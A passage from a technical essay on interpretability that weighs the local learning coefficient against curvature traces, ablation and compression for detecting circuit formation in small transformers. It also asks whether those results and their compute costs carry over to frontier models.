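The trace nearly doubles and the estimated LLC falls by about a quarter, while the true LLC stays the same. The trace mostly reflects the steep direction, whose contribution to the estimate was already close to its maximum. A count of directions above a chosen curvature would also detect the change in the shallow direction. Comparing the estimate with the trace alone therefore can't show that the estimate contains information beyond curvature.

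The Hessian trace can also be misleading at checkpoints that are not minima, because positive and negative curvatures can cancel. Cullen and colleagues give the example of $x^2-y^2$, whose Hessian trace is zero although the surface is curved. The Fisher trace avoids this problem because the Fisher matrix is never negative in any direction.

### Curvature in the regression transformer

Hoogland and colleagues found a less consistent relationship between curvature and the LLC in their in-context regression transformer. They calculated the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues (the curvatures in the steepest directions) from a batch of 1,024 examples.

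| Approximate steps | Estimated LLC | Hessian measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–20,000 | Rises | Rise |
| 20,000–40,000 | Rises | Fall |
| 40,000–120,000 | Falls | Fall |
| 120,000–320,000 | Falls | Start to rise |

They report that the Hessian measures miss three of the network's four stage boundaries. But they placed those boundaries at the plateaus of the LLC curve. If they had placed them at the turning points of the Hessian curve instead, the LLC would have missed the ones near steps 20,000 and 120,000. So the two measures differ, but we would need evidence of what changed in the network at each of those times to decide which is more useful.

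The training loss is an even simpler measure. According to Hoogland and colleagues, two of the four boundaries are clearly visible in the loss curve, including the one where the LLC changes from rising to falling. The loss alone would therefore have shown that something had changed at those two boundaries. There is some independent evidence for the later fall in the LLC, since many weights in the final layer normalisation go to zero during it. One could test whether the LLC indicates the collapse in these weights better than simpler measures do by first fixing a definition of when the collapse begins and ends, then comparing all the curves with those times.

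### Curvature in the two-layer language model

A comparison in the two-layer language model is more informative because its induction circuit is known. Wang and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace using 100 text samples and 50 random vectors. The whole-network trace detected the boundary between LM1 and LM2, where the network starts to use more than the current token, and the boundary between LM3 and LM4, shortly before the main rise in prefix-matching. It did not detect the boundary between LM2 and LM3, and it kept rising after LM4, when the estimated LLC mostly levelled off.

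The missed boundary is where the LLC begins to fall in LM3, the stage named for previous-token heads. Other runs suggest that detecting this boundary is not an advantage for the LLC. Wang and colleagues trained three more networks, and some had no LM3 stage, although every network developed at least one previous-token head and one induction head. The whole-network LLC therefore does not have to fall for the circuit to form, so a measure that misses the fall has not necessarily missed the circuit.

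The LLC distinguishes individual heads better than the Hessian trace does. In the refined LLC curves, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, form a separate group. In the Hessian traces, 1:7 stands out because it peaks late, but 1:6 could plausibly belong with the heads that predict common phrases. The Hessian traces of the two previous-token heads are more informative, since their plateaus last until the heads' composition scores with the induction heads reach a maximum.

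Such events are hard to identify in the Hessian traces because the curves are noisy. It is unclear whether to date a change by a peak or by the end of a plateau, and head 1:6 has two peaks, one of which may be an artefact. When Wang and colleagues used computer code instead of general text, the traces were too noisy to interpret. Some earlier runs with less compute had been less noisy, which suggests that the method of calculation caused some of the noise.

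Two other curvature measures did worse, but the comparison was not equal. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the Fisher trace with only 30 samples and 5 random vectors, and they generated new text from the model at every checkpoint, which added noise. The Fisher trace curve still had largely the same shape as the Hessian trace curve. For LLC estimates, they reset the random seed at each checkpoint so that the chains used the same batches and noise, which smooths the curve. One could similarly reuse samples for the Fisher trace.

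The Hessian rank barely changed during training, and Wang and colleagues consider this inconclusive. To estimate the rank, they had to choose a curvature below which a direction counted as flat, and in one version they chose 500. Under the quadratic formula, a direction with a curvature of about 7 gets half its full weight at their LLC settings. If both calculations scaled the loss the same way, the rank excluded many directions that contributed substantially to the LLC estimate. The other version set the cutoff at 7% of the largest eigenvalue, so the cutoff changed during training. A rank estimate with a fixed cutoff near 7 would be a fairer comparison with the LLC.

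Another alternative is resampling ablation, in which Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with the output it gave on a different piece of text. At the end of training, this ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the refined LLC, and the Hessian trace gave a similar order. They add that ablations generally take less compute.

The two methods also differed in what they showed clearly. Ablation scores separated head 0:0 from the other phrase-predicting heads for much of training, while 0:0 was spreading its attention over earlier spaces. The refined LLC was better at showing that 0:0 eventually became an ordinary phrase-predicting head, and it made induction head 1:6 easier to distinguish. These differences support using both methods, especially since ablation changes a head's output while estimating the LLC changes its weights.

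### Counting features and compressing weights

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* compares the LLC with a count of the features a network represents. It takes the components that a sparse autoencoder finds and calculates each one's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The effective number of features is

$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Four components with equal shares of the activation give $F=4$. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. A rarely active component therefore adds less to the count than one in constant use.

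In a small network learning addition modulo 53, the feature count and the estimated LLC had a correlation of 0.91 across checkpoints, but their timing differed. The estimated LLC rose at first and then declined smoothly, while the feature count dropped sharply as the network generalised. In this run, the feature count, the simpler measure, showed the time of generalisation more clearly than the LLC did.

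The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests because it comes from 100 checkpoints of one run, and neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. Any two quantities that mostly decline during training would be highly correlated. Since the study did not measure the Fourier circuit, the drop could reflect the removal of memorised answers, as could the fall in the LLC.

The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In a separate test in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, it levelled off as the autoencoder grew larger when the penalty on activation was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it kept growing because the autoencoder split features into finer and finer components. The paper therefore recommends comparing counts only between networks analysed with the same settings. The method may also need a lot of compute, since it requires trained autoencoders for the networks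 it compares.

The rank of a weight matrix is easier to compute than the LLC, but it detects different changes. In the toy model of superposition, going from five to six represented features raises the LLC by 1.5 while the effective rank stays at 2. In a network trained to sort noisy lists, the matrices became lower in rank as the heads took on opposing roles, but the LLC did not register this change.

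Compressibility is more closely related to the LLC, which describes how many extra bits it takes to specify the parameters as the allowed loss shrinks. But a compression test uses one tolerance and one way of rounding. In the $(ab-1)^2$ example, if rounding must keep the loss below 0.01, each parameter can be off by about 0.05 at $(1, 1)$ but only about 0.01 at $(10, 0.1)$. The second point needs a grid about five times finer, although the LLC is the same at both. Rounding each parameter in proportion to its size would remove the difference.

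Some recent work nearly tracks a circuit using compression or curvature alone. In Zhang and colleagues' 48-layer transformer, the weights became more compressible as the Fourier representation formed, although both changes could reflect a general trend in training. The Fisher traces in Pythia-1B tracked ablation effects, but mostly after the circuit had appeared.

### A fair contest

A better comparison would start with networks in which the circuit forms at different times. For modular addition, researchers could train networks from many seeds and date the circuit's formation from restricted and excluded loss, which measure how much the known frequencies contribute. For induction, they could use the networks that Wang and Murfet trained on reweighted text, in which the circuit formed early, at the usual time or hardly at all.

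They would fix the events before looking at the competing curves. An event might be the first checkpoint at which excluded loss has risen by a tenth of its eventual increase, or at which prefix-matching has reached half its final value. They would use the same rule to smooth every measure's curve and find its turning points. The test should also include periods in which the circuit doesn't change, because a measure whose curve turns constantly will detect every event and still be useless.

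Every measure would use the same checkpoints and the same total compute, including compute for tuning. Researchers would tune on some runs, then freeze the settings and test on others. Matching compute matters because LLC estimation can require a lot of it. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on a single A100 graphics processor for their original estimates for the two-layer language model, although runs with fewer chains took much less time. They argue that LLC estimation scales better with model size than computing the full Hessian, but Hutchinson's method avoids computing the full Hessian, and Wang and colleagues describe its compute as comparable to that of the LLC.

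The main question would be how much the LLC improves predictions once the simpler measures are known. A high correlation between the LLC and the circuit does not answer this. Suppose a circuit measure has a correlation of 0.95 with the weight norm and 0.86 with the LLC estimate, and the norm and the LLC estimate have a correlation of 0.90 with each other. After adjusting for the norm, the correlation between the LLC estimate and the circuit measure is only about 0.04.

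Researchers could use the loss, the weight norm, the Hessian trace and the matrix ranks to predict when the circuit forms, then add the LLC estimate and check whether it improves predictions for runs not used for fitting. Each run should count as one observation, however many checkpoints it has. Otherwise, a slow trend shared by two curves would be counted as separate evidence of agreement at every checkpoint.

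The list of simpler measures should also include a count of curvatures, weighted as the sampler weights them. If adding this count removes the LLC estimate's advantage, the estimate was useful because it summarised the curvatures better than the trace does. If the advantage remains, researchers would need to rule out differences in sampling noise and drift from the checkpoint before attributing the advantage to higher-order degeneracy.

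## What the toy results license for frontier models

Even if a fair comparison in small networks showed that the LLC detects circuits better than simpler measures, it would not show that the LLC works in frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Extending the result to them takes an argument with four premises:

1. In small models, the LLC changes when a known circuit forms.
2. The estimator measures the same thing in a large model as in a small one.
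3. The mechanisms of a large model form in events far enough apart to tell one from another.
4. A researcher can trace a change in the estimate to one mechanism.

The small-model results support a narrower claim than the one at the top of this list. The whole-network estimate can rise or fall as a circuit forms, so someone watching an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which to look for. Estimates for single heads were more informative in the two-layer language model. The claim most worth extrapolating is that a component's refined LLC changes as the component takes on a role.

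### Why the results might carry over

The theory, including the form of the volume law and the free-energy formula, does not depend on a model's size. The estimator recovered theoretical values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Wang and Murfet start from the hypothesis, called structural Bayesianism, that the posterior around a network's parameters encodes the network's internal structure. A circuit determines which weight changes leave the output unchanged and which can be cancelled by changes elsewhere, so the shape of the posterior should depend on how the network computes its answers. If this holds for a transformer with 3 million parameters, there is no obvious size at which it should stop holding.

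Some circuits also appear in both small and larger models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the models complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. Across model sizes, attention heads with the same functions appeared after similar amounts of training, and the overall algorithm for this task was similar. If the circuits are alike and the same theory applies, it is reasonable to expect similar geometry.

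The other argument for extrapolating is that interventions work. Reweighting the training data changed both the induction circuit and the susceptibilities of a small model. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used the same method to change the behaviour of a 9-billion-parameter model.

The theory's formulas become exact for a fixed model as the amount of data grows without limit. They do not specify how much more data a larger model needs, so the lack of a stated size limit in the theory is less reassuring than it seems. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* notes that its framework, which rests on the same theory, does not yet explain abilities gained after pretraining through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Frontier models acquire important abilities in those stages.

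### Measurements above a billion parameters

Besides the bracket study in Pythia-1B, three studies have taken such measurements in models with more than a billion parameters. Ji and colleagues point out that work at this scale had no independently identified mechanism to compare with, so each study relied on another kind of check.

| Study | Largest model measured | Quantity | Independent check |
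|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Susceptibilities of attention heads | Sparse-autoencoder features in a smaller model |
| *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | Pythia-6.9B | Whole-model LLC estimate | How much compression the weights tolerate |
| Wang, Donoway and Murfet | Gemma 2 9B reward model | Susceptibilities of benchmark losses | Effect of retraining |

Gordon and colleagues did most of their analysis on Pythia-14M. They computed its heads' susceptibilities to 780,000 tokens in context, then used a clustering algorithm, which found 510 groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities. One group contains *will*, *must*, *should* and *would* after a subject. An asterisk belongs to different groups when it means multiplication and when it marks italics, so the groups depend on a token's function as well as its identity. For 259 of the groups, the researchers found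 a matching sparse-autoencoder feature in Pythia-70M.

They then tested whether the groups hold together in larger models by measuring conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links to similar tokens that lead outside the group. Conductance is about 1 for random sets of tokens, but it stayed well below 1 for the Pythia-14M groups in every model up to 1.4 billion parameters. Random sets are an easy baseline, because tokens that look alike would probably stay together in almost any model. A harder baseline would be groups made from the text alone, such as all tokens with the same identity and the same preceding token.

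When the researchers clustered the larger models' own susceptibilities, they found fewer groups, between 241 and 358. They suggest that sampling may be harder in larger models, distances may be noisier, or the models may respond to more patterns at once. The first two would be measurement failures and the third a fact about the models, and we cannot tell which is right from the number of groups. Because the groups consist of tokens, matching them to features also does not test whether susceptibilities find the right heads.

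### Whether the estimator measures the same thing

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares LLC estimates with how coarsely a model's weights can be rounded. The researchers restricted each weight to a set of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats. For a wide range of checkpoints, this number increased linearly with the estimated LLC. The linear fits explained at least 98% of the variation after the researchers excluded some checkpoints.

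The fit is less informative than that figure suggests. In most of these models, the LLC estimate simply rises throughout training, and plotting the number of allowed values against the training step gives similar curves. The theory also does not explain the size of the effect. Its formula for the number of bits per weight is

$$b\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ the allowed rise in loss. With $\lambda=300$, $d=6.9$ billion and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this gives about 0.00000004 bits. A weight that can take more than one value needs at least one bit, so nearly all the bits must come from constants the formula leaves out, such as how steep the loss is in each direction.

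The size of the LLC estimates is a more serious problem. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports values in the hundreds at $n\beta=30$. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models' loss averaged 3.3 nats higher than the checkpoint's, and that they gave the correct token about 1/28 of the probability the checkpoint did. In the bracket study, Ji and colleagues rejected any draw that changed the loss by 0.1 nats or more. Under that limit, an estimate at $n\beta=30$ could not exceed 3.

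The Pythia estimates therefore probably describe models that have lost most of what they learned. As in the bracket study, such estimates can rise during training just because the checkpoint's own loss falls. If the draws' loss stays the same, each one-nat drop in the checkpoint's loss adds 30 to the estimate.

The sampler settings also differ between models. The step size falls from 0.001 for Pythia-14M to 0.000003 for Pythia-6.9B, and the chains are half as long. A comparison of the two models' estimates would partly reflect how far their chains travelled. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* avoids such comparisons by keeping the settings fixed within each model, so its results cannot show whether the LLC measures the same thing at both sizes.

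### What the reward-model experiment tested

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use these scores to train the language model. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers, even when a plainer answer is better. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured the susceptibility of three losses to each pair, one for benchmark questions where style favoured the right answer, one where it favoured neither answer, and one where it favoured the wrong answer. They then used these susceptibilities to reweight the pairs and retrained the model.

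Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds, where style favoured the wrong answer. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style favoured the right answer, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also tried a simpler rule that set the weights by answer length alone, but it did far worse because it overcorrected the bias and lost much more accuracy on a second benchmark. The earlier experiment on the induction circuit had no such comparison.

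This is good evidence that susceptibilities can guide useful changes to the training data of a 9-billion-parameter model. It is only indirect evidence about mechanisms, because it comes from losses on benchmark questions, which do not belong to any head or layer. The researchers applied the same weights to Gemma 2 27B without taking new measurements, and the bias fell there too. They take this as a sign that the weights capture something about the data. If so, the result provides little evidence about the internal structure of the network they measured.

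### Many mechanisms forming at once

Tigges and colleagues tracked four types of head: induction heads, successor heads (which continue sequences such as days of the week), copy-suppression heads, and name-mover heads (which copy the right name in the sentence about John and Mary). All four emerged at similar times, mostly between about 2 and 8 billion training tokens. Pythia models see 2.1 million tokens per step, so this period runs from roughly step 950 to step 3,800 and includes only three public checkpoints, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Even a perfect measurement of the whole model could not separate four mechanisms using so few checkpoints.

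*Compressibility Measures Complexity* starts its LLC curves at step 2,000, after the models had trained on 4.2 billion tokens. The curves are smooth except for the smallest models, but they begin too late to show whether the estimate changed direction as the induction heads emerged.

Saving more checkpoints would help only if the events are far enough apart. Suppose a model forms 1,000 mechanisms at independent random times, each taking 1% of the run. On average 10 are forming at any moment, and this number typically varies by about 3, or a third of the average. With 100,000 mechanisms, the average is 1,000 and the typical variation is about 32, or 3%. If all mechanisms contribute equally, the curve becomes smoother as their number grows, even if each one forms abruptly. Nobody knows how many mechanisms a frontier model has, but the 510 groups of tokens in Pythia-14M suggest that even a very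 small language model responds to hundreds of patterns.

Some mechanisms may form gradually. Pythia-1B learned to match brackets this way, so an alarm may have no single moment to detect.

Measuring components individually reduces the crowding but introduces other difficulties. Tigges and colleagues found that different heads can take over parts of a circuit while the algorithm stays the same. A change in one head's refined LLC might therefore mean that another head has taken over its role, not that the model has learned anything new. Components can also share a role, which then can't be detected from any single reading. And in Pythia-1B, most of the change in a component's Fisher trace came from other parts of the network.

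Susceptibilities offer more information because they measure the response to many tokens. But Gordon and colleagues show mathematically that the response to each token is a weighted sum of responses to all the patterns that make the token likely. A group of tokens may indicate a pattern that the model responds to, but researchers still have to work out which components produce the response and how.

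### How much compute it would take

Each draw takes about as much compute as a training step on the same text. The usual rule of thumb is six operations for every token and every active parameter (a parameter the model uses on that token). For a model with 50 billion active parameters, 2,000 draws with 100,000 tokens each take

$$6\times(5\times10^{10})\times10^{5}\times2{,}000=6\times10^{19}\ \text{operations}$$

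The draws for one estimate use 200 million tokens in total, so if the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the estimate takes a fifty-thousandth of its training compute.

Reported running times lead to a similar conclusion. An estimate for Pythia-6.9B used about 26 million tokens, or $1.1\times10^{18}$ operations, and took 3.5 hours on one H200 graphics processor. At the same speed, the larger estimate would take about eight days on one processor, or a few hours on 50. A developer could easily run the larger estimate at 100 checkpoints.

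Measuring 10,000 components at each of those checkpoints takes a million estimates and $6\times10^{25}$ operations. That is roughly a tenth of the largest published estimate of the compute used to train any model, and 20 times the compute needed to train the model in this example. Researchers could save about half the compute by reusing stored outputs from earlier layers. They could also measure whole layers first and examine individual heads only where something changed, although opposite changes within a layer might cancel out. Looking for redundancy would take far more compute, because 10,000 components form about 50 million pairs, and measuring every pair at a single checkpoint would take $3\times10^{27}$ operations.

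Even 2,000 draws may be too few, because splitting them among four chains gives each chain only 500 steps, and the shallow direction in the earlier two-curvature example needed about 5,000. Compute is therefore a small obstacle to measuring the learning coefficient of the whole model but a large one to measuring those of its components, and more reliable sampling would require more compute for both.

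Susceptibilities also take a lot of compute. Gordon and colleagues used 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days on Pythia-1.4B, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours. The model in this example has more than thirty times as many parameters.

### Access to weights and checkpoints

The sampler has to change a model's weights and compute gradients, so an outside researcher cannot use it on a model available only through a company's interface. Downloadable weights are enough to measure the finished model, but studying when a mechanism formed also requires checkpoints from training. The estimate is meaningful only relative to some distribution of data, ideally the one used in training.

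For most frontier models, only the developer has all of these. Storage is not a serious obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 checkpoints take 200 terabytes. But the developer would have to decide before training to save them, and save them often enough to separate changes that happen close together.

Outsiders can still study later stages of training when a developer releases the weights. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained their reward model from public weights on a public preference dataset, so they had access to everything in that stage. The same approach could show how a model changes during fine-tuning, but not which mechanisms it formed in pretraining.

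For closed models, a developer could run the measurements and give outside researchers the results. The researchers would also need the sampler settings, the average loss of the draws and the results of repeated runs, because a smooth LLC curve alone would not show whether the sampler had worked.

### Tests between toy models and frontier models

One intermediate test is to plant a circuit in a larger model. Researchers could continue training an open model with several billion parameters, replacing a small share of its training text with modular addition written in invented symbols. Someone outside the measuring team would choose when the replacement begins. One control model would be trained on the same symbols with random answers, which it could only memorise, and another on ordinary text throughout. After confirming by ablation that the first model had formed the circuit, the researchers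 would check whether the LLC readings showed when and where it formed.

Varying the amount of planted text would show how large a change must be to show up in the LLC. A smooth curve would then rule out changes above that size. The main weakness is that a planted circuit may be unusually easy to find, because it has its own symbols and may share few components with the rest of the model.

The circuits that Tigges and colleagues traced avoid this weakness because they formed during ordinary pretraining. They looked for a circuit at every public checkpoint, keeping the fewest connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Refined LLCs could be estimated at the same checkpoints. The best test would come late in training, when one head takes over from another. The refined LLC of the new head should change then, while the refined LLCs of heads that play no part in the task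 should change no more often than at other times. These circuits are less certain than the one in Pythia-1B, because the search used gradients to approximate the effect of removing each connection.

Researchers could also run a blind trial like the one suggested for small networks, registering lists of heads before anyone reverse-engineers a larger model. They should also name periods when they expect no change. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and a later study finds a circuit of 20. A random list of 20 heads would include at least one head from the circuit about a third of the time, but four or more less than once in 1,000 tries. The researchers should register a second list based on the Fisher trace, since a successful LLC list would mean little if simple curvature produced the same list.

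### An alarm, a locator or an identifier

How much of the four-premise argument has to hold depends on what someone wants to use the LLC for.

An alarm is the least demanding use because it only has to show that something has changed. It needs no component readings and does not have to trace the change to one mechanism. But it has to detect changes that the loss and ordinary capability tests miss, without going off too often. If each of 100 checkpoints has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a run produces five on average, and each one could lead to weeks of reverse engineering. The planted-circuit test could measure both false alarms and missed circuits. Until someone runs such a test at scale, an LLC curve that triggers no alarm is no evidence that a frontier model has learned nothing important.

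Ablation can also locate the components involved, and it takes far less compute than the LLC. In the 50-billion-parameter example, ablating one component on 100,000 tokens takes only about $10^{16}$ operations, because it needs no gradients or repeated draws. Ablating all 10,000 components once takes $10^{20}$, less than two LLC estimates. To justify its extra compute, a refined LLC would therefore have to reveal something that ablation misses, such as a role that several heads share. The results from the two-layer language model give some reason to think the methods can complement each other, but in Pythia-1B the LLC agreed with ablation much less on ordinary text than on synthetic brackets.

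An LLC cannot identify what a model learned because it is only a number. Susceptibilities come closer, since they point to particular tokens or training examples that someone can read. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained their reward model, its accuracy on one set of safety questions fell by 44 points. They suspected training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, found 2,112 of them, and confirmed by ablation that these pairs caused much of the drop. This identified the data behind a change in a large model's behaviour, but to identify the mechanism they would also have had to find and intervene on the components that turn those examples into a lower score.
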